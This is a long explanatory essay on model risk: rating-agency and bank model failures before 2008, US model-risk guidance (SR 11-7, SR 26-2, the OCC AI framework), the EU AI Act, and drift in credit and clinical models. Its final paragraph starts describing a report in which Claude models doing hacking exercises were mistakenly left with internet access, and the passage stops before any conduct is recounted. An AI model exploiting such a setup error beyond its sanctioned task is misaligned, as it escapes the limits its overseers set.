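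Public comment could also make the scenarios milder, since banks have more reason than anyone else to comment. According to a Federal Reserve memo, the final 2026 scenarios included smaller shocks to some securities and commodities than first proposed. The Federal Reserve may have been correcting a mistake or conceding to the banks, and the change alone isn't enough to tell which. Averaging two years of results can also leave a bank with too small a buffer just when its risks have grown. If its results call for a buffer of 3 percent one year and 5 percent the next, it will have to hold only 4 percent in the second year.

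Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the final rules, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and leave banks less able to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the tests to set capital requirements and have supervisors use them more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

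Campbell reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026) that the banks' combined capital fell less in the June 2026 test than in any year since the 2020 reform. The banks may have become safer, or the test may have become easier for them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their own stress tests for 24 quarters in a row, so a pass rate can't show which is true.

A regulator could publish its main model and still run other scenarios that banks don't see in advance. The published test would set the capital requirement, and the unseen scenarios would show whether banks had moved into risks that the published test missed. OFHEO had planned to run such extra scenarios. They would matter only if the regulator had the authority and the will to act on a bad result from a test that banks had never seen.

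## Why were warnings not acted on, and what rules followed?

Before 2008, some firms trusted models whose weaknesses they could have found, and others kept using models despite having evidence that they were wrong. Firms need better checks to find a model's weaknesses, and someone with the power to stop its use once they know it is bad.

### The model S&P did not finish

Frank Raiter, who ran the mortgage rating group at the rating agency S&P until 2005, told a Senate subcommittee that S&P put off updating its default model (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010). The 1996 version used data on about 250,000 loans, and a version introduced around the start of 2003 used 650,000. Analysts collected data on 2.8 million loans for the next version. By early 2004, preliminary results suggested that the model in use underestimated the risk of some subprime and Alt-A loans. Alt-A loans fall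 between subprime and prime, and many have weak documentation. S&P did not adjust the model until March 2005. As far as Raiter knew, it never introduced the version based on 2.8 million loans.

Raiter's group asked for money to develop that version in its 2003, 2004 and 2005 budgets. Management refused each time without giving a reason, although the group's revenue had grown tenfold between 1995 and 2005. A March 2005 email, among the exhibits for *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, suggests a reason. Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research, wrote that S&P could have released the new version months earlier, but that staff had to "massage" its results for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect the company's market share.

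The company selling a mortgage security paid for its rating and could choose the agency that demanded the smallest cushion against losses. By 2004 S&P had between 92 and 96 percent of the mortgage market, so it had almost no new business to gain from a stricter model and might lose a lot.

Raiter thinks that using the new version promptly would have made the worst loans unprofitable to securitize, but that may be too optimistic. According to Parisi's email, the ratings that needed larger cushions were B and BB for subprime deals, and B, BB and BBB for Alt-A. The email did not mention AAA tranches, or the BBB subprime tranches that CDOs were buying. Issuers could also have taken their deals to Moody's or Fitch. An earlier update would probably have made some risky loans more expensive, but it might not have prevented most of the later losses.

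A separate surveillance group at S&P reviewed bonds the company had already rated, and its manager refused to use the rating model. According to Raiter, senior managers feared that re-rating old bonds with each new model would make ratings volatile and cost the company revenue. So when S&P corrected the model in March 2005, bonds from 2004 kept ratings from a version with known faults.

The same problem came up with S&P's CDO software later that year. S&P introduced "tolerance bands", which let an existing deal keep its rating if the new software's result was close enough to the old one. In February 2006, an employee described the bands as a cushion against rating changes caused only by the new model. If a new model shows that the old one was too optimistic, leaving the old ratings alone hides that information from bondholders, though investors have reasons to dislike ratings that move with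 every software update.

### Analysts at Moody's who objected

Moody's had warned publicly about mortgage risks since July 2003, but its analysts could endanger their jobs by taking a strict view of those risks. Richard Michalek, a former senior analyst, told the Senate that Brian Clarkson, who had recently become head of structured finance, had asked investment banks which analysts they found difficult. Michalek said the banks named him, among others, and Clarkson then met with him and asked him why he shouldn't be fired.

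Eric Kolchinsky, who managed ratings of subprime CDOs, said managers understood that they would lose their jobs if they lost market share. They had to justify even a drop of a few percentage points. Former employees gave these accounts after the ratings had failed, but emails from the time support them. In October 2007, when Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, managers were asked in a message whether they should worry that the company's share of CDO deals had slipped from more than 98 percent to 94 percent.

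S&P and Moody's began mass downgrades in July 2007. Within days of each other, S&P downgraded 612 subprime securities originally worth $7.3 billion, and Moody's downgraded 399 worth $5.2 billion. Senate staff called the mass downgrades perhaps the most important immediate trigger of the crisis (Insurance Journal, 2011). These securities made up less than 2 percent of the $732 billion of subprime securities outstanding at the end of 2006, so the downgrades must have affected the market mainly by casting doubt on all the other ratings. If the agencies had started re-rating old bonds in 2005, investors would have learned of the problem more gradually, and before lenders made the loans of 2006 and 2007.

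### Countrywide and Citigroup

Some lenders received warnings about the loans themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Countrywide executives recognized in September 2004 that many of their loans could have "catastrophic consequences". Less than a year later, they noted that some high-risk loans could also bring financial and reputational catastrophe to the company, but Countrywide kept making them.

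At Citigroup, Richard Bowen supervised the underwriters who checked mortgages that the bank bought from other lenders. He told the commission that in mid-2006 he found that about 60 percent of these loans were defective, and that the figure later passed 80 percent. A loan counted as defective if it broke Citigroup's rules or lacked required documents, so many of these borrowers may still have been able to repay. Bowen warned managers repeatedly, and in November 2007 he emailed Robert Rubin, a senior member of the board. Bowen said his staff shrank from 220 people to two after he raised the alarm. Rubin told the commission that the bank had acted promptly on the email, but Bowen sent it almost a year and a half after he discovered the problem.

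### UBS trusted the AAA rating

The people in charge of the Swiss bank UBS believed their risk measures. UBS wrote down $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of that came from "super senior" tranches, the safest slices of CDOs, ranked above even the other AAA tranches. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's report on the losses, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), explains why senior managers had trouble seeing these positions.

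UBS relied heavily on value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio could lose in all but the worst few cases. Its systems counted AAA tranches as adding nothing to this number, so the tranches did not appear in key risk reports. The reports also left out positions that the bank considered hedged, even when the hedge covered only losses up to 2 to 4 percent of the position's value. If a $1 billion tranche with a 2 percent hedge lost 30 percent of its value, UBS would lose $280 million on a position missing from those reports.

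By mid-2007 UBS held about $50 billion of super senior tranches. The tranches paid little interest, but UBS lent to all its trading desks on the same cheap terms, whatever they bought. Even a profit margin of 0.1 percentage points on $50 billion would bring in $50 million a year. In its April 2008 shareholder report, as quoted by Lanka Business Online, UBS admitted that its pay system gave staff "insufficient incentives to protect the UBS franchise long-term." It also said that its risk control team had not sufficiently challenged the CDO desk.

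People elsewhere in the bank had raised doubts:

- UBS's own research analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", and the Senate exhibits date a call with that title to November 2006. But the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer.
- Internal auditors told a risk committee that losses could suddenly reach a CDO's AAA tranches. They had noticed this while studying losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business within UBS. The committee asked for an analysis of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.
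- Staff considered harsher settings for the risk models and discarded them as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank's risk measures used five years of data from a good period.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that UBS did not understand the size and nature of its subprime exposure until August 2007. It found no evidence that risk controllers had recognized the danger and deliberately ignored it. An article on lukashaessig.ch, a Swiss journalist's site, however, says that risk managers proposed a rigorous stress test of the bank's US securities, but senior managers delayed and the proposal was shelved because of internal disagreements.

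The two accounts differ on how much UBS's senior managers had heard, but in both cases UBS's failure was different from S&P's. The people who built S&P's model had measured its error and asked for money to fix it. At UBS, the doubts came from analysts and auditors outside the trading business, and nobody had used them to estimate how much the bank could lose. Senior managers never received a total of all subprime positions before subtracting hedges, which would have been a simple place to start.

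### The 2011 guidance and "effective challenge"

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had issued guidance on validating models in May 2000, before the crisis. In April 2011, it and the Federal Reserve published much broader guidance on model risk management, the practice of validating, monitoring and governing models so that their errors don't cause serious losses. Bankers usually call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number.

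The main principle in the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people look for a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They need the skill to find a problem, an incentive to report it, and enough influence to make the bank respond. S&P's analysts had the skill to see that their model was too optimistic, but lacked the influence to replace it. Moody's analysts had an incentive to keep quiet if clients could get them fired.

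To make such challenge more likely, the regulators asked for independent validation. The people who judge a model should generally not have built it, use it or have a stake in the result, and they should have the authority to take problems to senior managers. Validation has three parts:

1. **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. For a default model, they might ask whether the data include any period of falling house prices.
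2. **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether its products, customers or markets have changed enough to require a new model. It also examines how often staff override the model, since frequent overrides suggest that something is wrong with it.
3. **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares predictions with what happened, including in periods that the model's builders did not use. The regulators wrote that a hold-out sample is no substitute for this test. For models that predict far ahead, such as those for two-year defaults, they also wanted early-warning measures that start soon after the model goes into use.

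The regulators had clearly learned from the mortgage crisis. They warned that loss estimates can become too optimistic in good times, and that a bank could make costly decisions if its credit models were slow to reflect changes in lending standards. They also noted that model users rarely question results that benefit them. Banks were to review each model at least once a year. If validation found a serious fault, they were to stop using the model or restrict it tightly until they had fixed it.

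These rules would have addressed much of what went wrong at UBS, but they would not have applied to S&P or Moody's, which are not banks. A 2006 law lets the Securities and Exchange Commission oversee rating agencies but forbids it to regulate the substance of their models. Even at banks, the guidance did not guarantee that managers would accept a bad result. Managers at Silicon Valley Bank, which was subject to it, responded to a warning about interest-rate risk by changing the model's assumption about deposits.

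### What replaced it in April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation. Under it, banks should still consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, and check models they buy from vendors. The main changes are to the guidance's scope and how firmly regulators apply it.

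| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All sizes, with simpler methods for simpler banks | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods in general | "Complex" quantitative methods, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | If validation isn't feasible, for example for lack of data, with other safeguards | Also possible for an urgent business need, with other safeguards |
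| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the guidance |

A smaller bank may still need to follow the guidance if it relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. The new text leaves out the earlier warnings about good times and about users who don't question favorable results.

The regulators also wrote that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though a footnote says they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An examiner who finds that a bank has never validated an important default model therefore can't criticize the bank merely for departing from the guidance, and would have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law.

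SR 26-2 still covers ordinary machine-learning models, such as a credit model built from decision trees. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as sending a payment. The regulators called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and told banks to decide on suitable controls themselves. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out the risks alone.

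### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

The OCC partly filled this gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for bank examiners, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following a recent executive order, the agency uses "Super Intelligence" for what the government used to call artificial intelligence, and the term doesn't imply that a system is smarter than people. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the others.

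It sorts controls by how much harm a system could do and how much freedom it has to act, not by how advanced it is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Before deploying a system, a bank might record what it may do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work. For riskier uses, a person might approve each action before it happens, or watch the system and be able to step in.

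According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. This would help with a system that almost always works well but occasionally makes a very expensive mistake. But the law firm points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards. Most of its advice describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

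The OCC doesn't require banks to add up AI risks across their businesses. This avoids paperwork, and an error in a customer-service system may have little to do with one in fraud detection. But if both systems run on the same outside model, one fault could affect both. UBS missed a similar connection when it reported its subprime positions separately and after subtracting hedges.

### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

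The European Union has taken a stricter approach. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless they are used to detect financial fraud. Companies that supply such systems must manage their risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also keep the systems acceptably accurate throughout their use and monitor them after sale.

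Lenders must also monitor the system, assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it, and tell applicants that they are using it. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states then settled on December 2, 2027, for credit scoring. US banks therefore had guidance on such models long before the EU's duties take effect, although the EU's will be binding.

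The two sets of rules also protect different people. The AI Act mainly aims to protect applicants from unfair or unexplained decisions. Its preamble says that models banks use to calculate their capital requirements should not count as high-risk. A model that predicted half as many defaults as occurred, but treated all applicants alike, would mostly hurt the bank and its investors. The Act's accuracy requirement might catch this error in a lending model, but banking rules would have to deal with it in a capital model.

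### Should the guidance be lighter?

The OCC argues that examiners should concentrate on serious financial risks. The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies* reports that Comptroller Jonathan Gould gave this reason for the agency's wider program of lighter supervision. Under the old system, a small bank could spend money validating a model that had hardly changed and had little effect on its finances. Before SR 26-2, the OCC had already told community banks that they didn't have to validate every model annually, saying people had misread the earlier guidance. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that the agency wanted supervision to be flexible and based on risk.

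Detailed rules can also encourage banks to produce documents instead of finding errors. OFHEO's stress test was specific and binding but still used outdated weights for years. Rules for AI agents could go out of date much faster.

The argument against lighter guidance is that internal critics need outside support. Suppose a validator wants to suspend a profitable model, and the business that uses it objects. Under SR 11-7, the validator could warn that examiners would criticize the bank for keeping a model with a known fault. Under SR 26-2, the validator has to argue that the fault is serious enough to be unsafe, which is hard to show while profits are high and few borrowers are defaulting. S&P's analysts were in a similar position in 2004, when they had evidence of an error but no large losses.

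The $30 billion threshold has a similar weakness. A small bank's mistake may not threaten the financial system, but many small banks can buy the same model from one vendor and make the same mistake together. Regulators who examine each bank in proportion to its size could miss this shared risk. They could instead examine a widely used model once, at the vendor, and share the results with the banks that use it.

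Regulators had a strong case for reducing routine work on minor models, but a weaker one for promising not to criticize non-compliance, because that promise also covers the models that matter most. They could have dropped the annual review for low-risk models and still required independent validation for any model whose failure could threaten the bank.

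## Have machine-learning credit models held up better when conditions changed?

Many lenders now use machine-learning models, which can find patterns that a logit formula leaves out. In 2020, Kiefer and Mayock tested only one such method, a random forest, which usually predicted defaults less accurately than their logit model. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 use gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Three of these studies use mortgages from before and after the 2008 crash. The pandemic also tested models that lenders were using at the time.

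### Training on the boom and testing on the crisis

In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan (2026) developed models on Fannie Mae loans made through 2005 and tested them on about 135,000 loans made from 2007 to 2009. The default rate was 1.3 percent for 2004 loans and 9.8 percent for 2007 loans. The models use each loan's first twelve months of payments and inputs such as the credit score to predict whether the borrower will fall 90 days behind in the next two years. This is easier than judging an application, because some borrowers have already missed payments by then.

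The basic model ranked the crisis loans well, with an AUROC of 0.857. When Tan mixed loans from different years and held out a random part for testing, the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.885. Tan treats the scores as a ranking and doesn't compare predicted with actual defaults, so the test can't show whether the model also stayed calibrated.

Tan then added the national unemployment rate and the past year's change in house prices to the model as ordinary inputs. This raised the AUROC by 0.017 in the random test but lowered it by 0.002 on the crisis loans. Tan attributes this to the trees' training data, which came from a boom when unemployment stayed between 4.4 and 5.6 percent and house prices rose.

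The economic data helped when Tan used them to change how the model reads a borrower's payment history. The model keeps running totals of payment trouble for each loan. In simplified form, it updates a total every month like this:

eₜ = a(zₜ) × eₜ₋₁ + c(zₜ) × g(xₜ)

Here xₜ measures the borrower's trouble in month t, such as how far behind they are on payments, and g converts it into points. The economic data is zₜ. The function a sets how much past trouble still counts, and c sets how much new trouble counts. Suppose a borrower has a total of 2 points and misses a payment worth 1 point. With a at 0.5 and c at 1, the new total is 2. If a downturn raises a to 0.9 and c to 2, the same missed payment brings the total to 3.8.

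This version raised the AUROC on the crisis loans by 0.015 to 0.021. In a repeat on Freddie Mac loans, the gain was 0.006 to 0.013. If a lender had used the Fannie Mae scores to turn away the riskiest fifth of the crisis loans, the default rate among the rest would have fallen from 1.60 percent to between 1.39 and 1.50 percent. Turning away only the riskiest tenth would have had almost no benefit. The gain was reliable only when Tan averaged five boosted models. In ten runs with single models, the effect ranged from −0.011 to +0.018.

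Most of the gain came from comparing borrowers across years. The AUROC includes pairs from different years, such as a 2007 defaulter and a 2009 borrower who repaid. A model that raises everyone's score in the worse year gets more of these pairs right, even if it ranks borrowers within 2007 no better. Tan found no clear improvement in ranking within the same year when using state house prices. A lender choosing among this month's applicants would therefore gain little, because they all face the same economy. Knowing which years are worse is a step toward better calibration, but the predicted number of defaults could still be far too low.

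The training data cover loans made through 2005, but they also include outcomes from the crisis. A loan made in December 2005 has complete outcomes only in December 2008, so no lender could have had this model when the first 2007 loans turned a year old. When Tan stopped at 2004 loans, whose outcomes end in 2007, the gain shrank to between 0.004 and 0.009. Tan attributes the drop to too little economic variation in a single year of loans, but losing the outcomes from 2008 may also have contributed.

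### Adding effects shared by a region or a year

Kündig and Sigrist (2025), in *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, address the shocks that hit many borrowers together. Their model is

P(default) = f(F(x) + b(t, s))

F(x) is the output of the boosted trees, f is the logit formula that turns it into a probability, and b is a hidden effect for year t and place s. The model estimates b from defaults that the inputs don't explain and assumes nearby places and years have similar effects. The effect b is like the shared economic factor M in the copula, except that b can differ between regions.

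The researchers used about 539,000 Freddie Mac mortgages. For each year from 2008 to 2022, they fitted the models to data from all earlier years and predicted that year's defaults. The table shows the results over all 15 years. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, and the last column gives the typical error in the predicted loss on the whole portfolio.

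| Model | AUROC | Calibration error, percentage points | Error in portfolio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no shared effects | 0.768 | 1.13 | $427 million |
| Linear, regional effects | 0.770 | 1.11 | $418 million |
| Linear, regional and yearly effects | 0.771 | 1.34 | $562 million |
| Boosted, regional effects | 0.772 | 0.90 | $382 million |
| Boosted, regional and yearly effects | 0.777 | 1.07 | $496 million |

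When both models included the same regional effects, replacing the linear formula with trees barely improved the ranking but cut the calibration error by about a fifth. Adding yearly effects to the boosted model improved its ranking but worsened its calibration, so a lender that chose its model by AUROC, which measures only ranking, would have picked the one that was worse at predicting total losses.

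The gains were largest in the crisis, when the boosted models' average predicted losses were almost $1 billion closer to the actual figure than the linear models'. The linear models predicted too much loss in 2009 and too little in 2010. The real difference would have been smaller, because Kündig and Sigrist count the whole unpaid balance of a defaulted loan as lost, while a lender usually recovers part of it by selling the house.

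The hidden effects were high in California, Florida, Nevada and Arizona from 2008 onward. One reason may be that the model calculates the current loan-to-value ratio from the house's original appraisal. That ratio can't show when a borrower owes more than the house is now worth, so the hidden effects probably include some of the damage from falling local prices.

### How often to retrain

Kündig and Sigrist refitted their models every year, which can be expensive for a bank that has to validate each new version. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested whether a lender could refit less often. They fitted a boosted model to LendingClub consumer loans made before 2010, then compared four update policies on loans made from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 5 units to retraining the model and 1 unit to recalibrating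 it, which adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how borrowers are ranked.

| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error, percentage points | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 | 45 |
| Update when an alarm goes off | 0.641 | 3.2 | 12 |

The alarm depended on how much the inputs had shifted. After a moderate shift, the lender recalibrated the model if its calibration was poor, and after a large shift it retrained the model. Over nine years, the lender retrained once and recalibrated twice. This policy kept most of the improvement in ranking at about a quarter of the cost of yearly retraining, but calibration was only slightly better than that of a model that was never updated.

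Recalibrating the model every year reduced its average error but made its performance vary more from year to year. The researchers think each correction partly fit the previous year's noise.

These results probably overstate how well the alarm policy works. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds by comparing 23 options on the same nine years they used to judge it. They also assumed that a lender knows each year's defaults as soon as the year ends, although defaults take longer to appear. Retraining may have helped partly because LendingClub was new in 2007 and the first model had few loans to learn from. The test years contain no crash, so they can't show whether an alarm would have come early enough in 2006.

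### Finding out what changed between 2006 and 2010

Retraining gives a bank a new model but doesn't explain why the old one failed. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, fitted one boosted model to Fannie Mae loans from the second quarter of 2006 and another to loans from the same quarter of 2010. They then built a correction layer of 15 readable rules that adjust the old model's score by adding or subtracting points. They set the points so that the corrected score came close to the new model's score on the 2010 loans. One rule subtracts 1.98 points for borrowers with credit scores below 706, marking them as riskier than the old model assumed.

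Among borrowers with scores below 706, the 2006 model underpredicted defaults on the 2010 loans, even though the default rate had fallen from 6.36 percent for the 2006 loans to 2.77 percent for the 2010 loans. Lenders had become much stricter, and the 2010 borrowers were safer in other recorded ways. Given those traits, the model predicted a default rate of only 2.4 percent, 13 percent below the actual rate. The change in recorded traits is covariate shift, and the gap between the predicted and actual rates is evidence of concept shift.

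The largest correction, −2.92 points, applies to loans with interest rates from 5.25 percent to just under 6 percent. A likely reason is that mortgage rates fell between 2006 and 2010, so a rate in that range was low in 2006 but high in 2010. Lenders may have given such a rate to favored borrowers in 2006 and to doubtful ones in 2010.

Lesnik and Schäfer, who work at the credit-modeling company Stratyfy, suggest adding the layer to a current model to simulate a future crisis. This could mislead a bank. Only 0.58 percent of the 2010 loans defaulted, so the layer describes careful lending after a crash rather than the losses during one. Building the layer also requires the outcomes of the new loans, so a bank can use it to diagnose a failure only after those outcomes are known.

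### The pandemic broke the link with unemployment

During the pandemic, unemployment reached 14.8 percent, but government support held down defaults. In a second test, Tan found default rates of 0.68 percent for Fannie Mae loans made in 2020 and 1.00 percent for 2021 loans, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 percent for loans made in 2015 and 2016. A model that had learned from 2008 to associate high unemployment with many defaults would have predicted far too many defaults.

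Kündig and Sigrist found a sharp rise in defaults in 2020, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because they counted every active loan that fell 90 days behind during 2020, whereas Tan's two-year window for a loan made in 2020 starts in 2021. Some of the borrowers they counted as defaulting may also have had permission to stop paying.

All of Kündig and Sigrist's models were much less accurate at ranking borrowers by risk in 2020 than in 2008, and then overestimated losses for 2021. The models with yearly effects overestimated the most, because they carried the 2020 shock forward into their 2021 predictions. Carrying a shock forward had helped after 2008, when default rates stayed high for several years.

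Tan's method of using economic data also helped less in the pandemic. It raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.005 on Fannie Mae loans, about a quarter to a third of the gain in the crisis, and gave no clear improvement over the basic model on Freddie Mac loans.

### Upstart in 2022 and 2025

Upstart's online marketplace uses a machine-learning model to approve and price consumer loans funded by banks, credit unions and investors. In March 2022, a Wedbush Securities analyst warned that the company's 2021 loan securitizations were deteriorating faster than those from 2018 to 2020. He added that the model had never been through a true recession (S&P Global, 2022).

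That August, Upstart's chief executive wrote in *Update on Upstart's Credit Performance and Funding Model* (Girouard, 2022) that five quarterly vintages sold to institutional investors would probably underperform and 12 would overperform. He expected every vintage funded by banks and credit unions, which lent to safer borrowers, to meet its target. Across the whole marketplace, Upstart expected a positive return on every vintage and an average of 9.8 percent a year, against a target of about 8 percent. Investors in the weak vintages were therefore earning less than planned, but not necessarily losing money overall. However, these returns included forecasts of future payments, and the average weighted each quarter equally, regardless of how much investors had lent in it.

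Girouard argued that the model still ranked borrowers well. Among almost two million loans, default rates rose steadily with the model's risk grade, and he said it separated safe from risky borrowers five times as precisely as FICO scores. He blamed the economy for the changes in overall defaults, which fell when stimulus payments began in 2020 and rose when they ended in late 2021. He wrote that it was "not realistic" to expect the model to reliably predict major economic events.

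This is the familiar combination of good discrimination and poor calibration, although the evidence comes from the company that sells the model. The explanation doesn't fully excuse the poor calibration, because Upstart didn't have to forecast a recession to know that temporary payments would end, and Girouard himself called the resulting increase in defaults "expected". A stress test with default rates at their pre-stimulus level could have shown whether investors would still earn their target return.

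Some lenders and investors paused or reduced their funding, and Upstart forecast a 25 percent drop in revenue from the second quarter of 2022 to the third. On the *UPST Q4 2022 Earnings Call*, Girouard compared the end of stimulus to a "simulated recession" for Upstart's borrowers. Upstart upgraded the model to react better to the economy and created a monthly index of how economic conditions affect defaults.

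In 2025 the model made the opposite error. Upstart (2025) told investors that when the index rose modestly in July and August, the model approved fewer loans and raised interest rates. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9 percent in the second quarter to 20.6 percent in the third, even though applications were at their highest in more than three years. According to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), the company made about $2.9 billion of loans in the quarter, less than the $3.3 billion analysts had expected. Its stock fell about 15 percent.

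Upstart (2025) described its platform as "performing exactly as designed" in a press release. On that day's investor call, Girouard acknowledged that the model was "overreacting", but said this was better than reacting too little. That is reasonable if the only harm is a few months of lost business and some good borrowers turned away. But the chief technology officer, Paul Gu, attributed part of the swing to the model's design and to chance variation in the data. A lender that makes its model more sensitive to the economy will catch some downturns earlier, but will also tighten lending when nothing is wrong.

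### Interactions and missing conditions

Boosted trees are good at finding interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In Kündig and Sigrist's model, credit scores matter less when a loan's interest rate is well above the current market rate. The model also captures curved relationships. Risk rises during roughly the first three years of a loan and then levels off, and the debt-to-income ratio makes little difference below 20 percent or above 50. A modeler would have to identify these patterns before adding them to a logit formula by hand.

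Trees have no such advantage when conditions go beyond the training data. Suppose a model has seen default rates of 1.0 percent when unemployment was 4.5 percent and 1.3 percent when it was 5.5 percent. A tree gives every higher unemployment rate the same prediction as the highest one it has seen. A logit model continues the trend:

| Unemployment | Tree's prediction | Logit's prediction |
|---|---|---|
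| 4.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 14.8% | 1.3% | 13.5% |

The logit model would have done better than the tree in the 2008 crisis, when defaults rose several-fold. In the pandemic, the tree would have come closer to the default rates on new Fannie Mae loans, but only by luck, since it did not account for government support. Like the logit model, Tan's functions a and c continue a trend beyond the training data, which may be why they helped more in 2008 than in the pandemic. Adding loans from 2008 to the training data would have led the tree to predict many defaults when unemployment was high, and probably made its predictions for the pandemic worse.

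## Do deployed AI systems fail in the same way?

Many hospitals use AI systems that estimate a patient's risk of illness, much as a default model estimates a borrower's risk of default. Kopanitsa (2026, *Validation is not enough*) followed four such systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. All four had passed their tests before launch. Nobody retrained them or changed their settings afterward, so any change in accuracy came from the conditions in which they were used.

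Kopanitsa measured ranking with the AUROC, and calibration partly with the calibration slope, b. An analyst finds b by fitting a new logit model whose only input is the old model's z:

new z = a + b × old z

A slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match differences in actual risk. At a slope of 0.71, if two patients' predicted odds differ tenfold, their actual odds differ only about fivefold.

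| System | AUROC: before launch | First 6 months | Later | Slope: before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from lab data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

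In the first two systems, calibration had clearly worsened within six months while the AUROC had barely moved. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late, as a lender would have. But in the system that used scans, the AUROC fell in the first six months, while the early change in its calibration slope was small enough to be chance.

Changes in the patients explained little of the decline. In the first system, the fall in the slope was about eight times as strongly associated with missing inputs as with changes in demographics. For example, lab results were sometimes still pending when the system ran, so a patient's record could look different from those of similar patients in the past. These associations come from a single organization, and missing data may have increased and calibration worsened for some other reason.

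*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles and Oh, 2021) found a similar cause in a model that predicts infections caught in hospital. The study compared the model's accuracy in live use in 2020–21 with its accuracy on stored records from the year before. Accuracy fell only slightly, and most of the drop came from differences in how the live system obtained and processed its data, not from changes in patients or care.

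### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers tested it on 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine and found it less effective than doctors there had thought, according to the NHLBI, a US government health institute. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic treatment as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

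In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, built from boosted trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the health systems, and the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

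The new version was better everywhere, but its scores still were not comparable across health systems. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, one health system would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. At those settings, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients flagged had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old version.

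*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally ranked patients less well and less consistently in outside studies than in Epic's own. These gaps come from moving a model between hospitals as well as from the passage of time. Lenders faced a similar problem when they used a model fitted to one kind of borrower on another kind.

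### When the test was not a test

Unlike a sepsis model, which does one narrow task, a general-purpose AI model can do thousands, so developers test it in artificial situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how four of the company's Claude models acted in real surroundings that they had been told were artificial. The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

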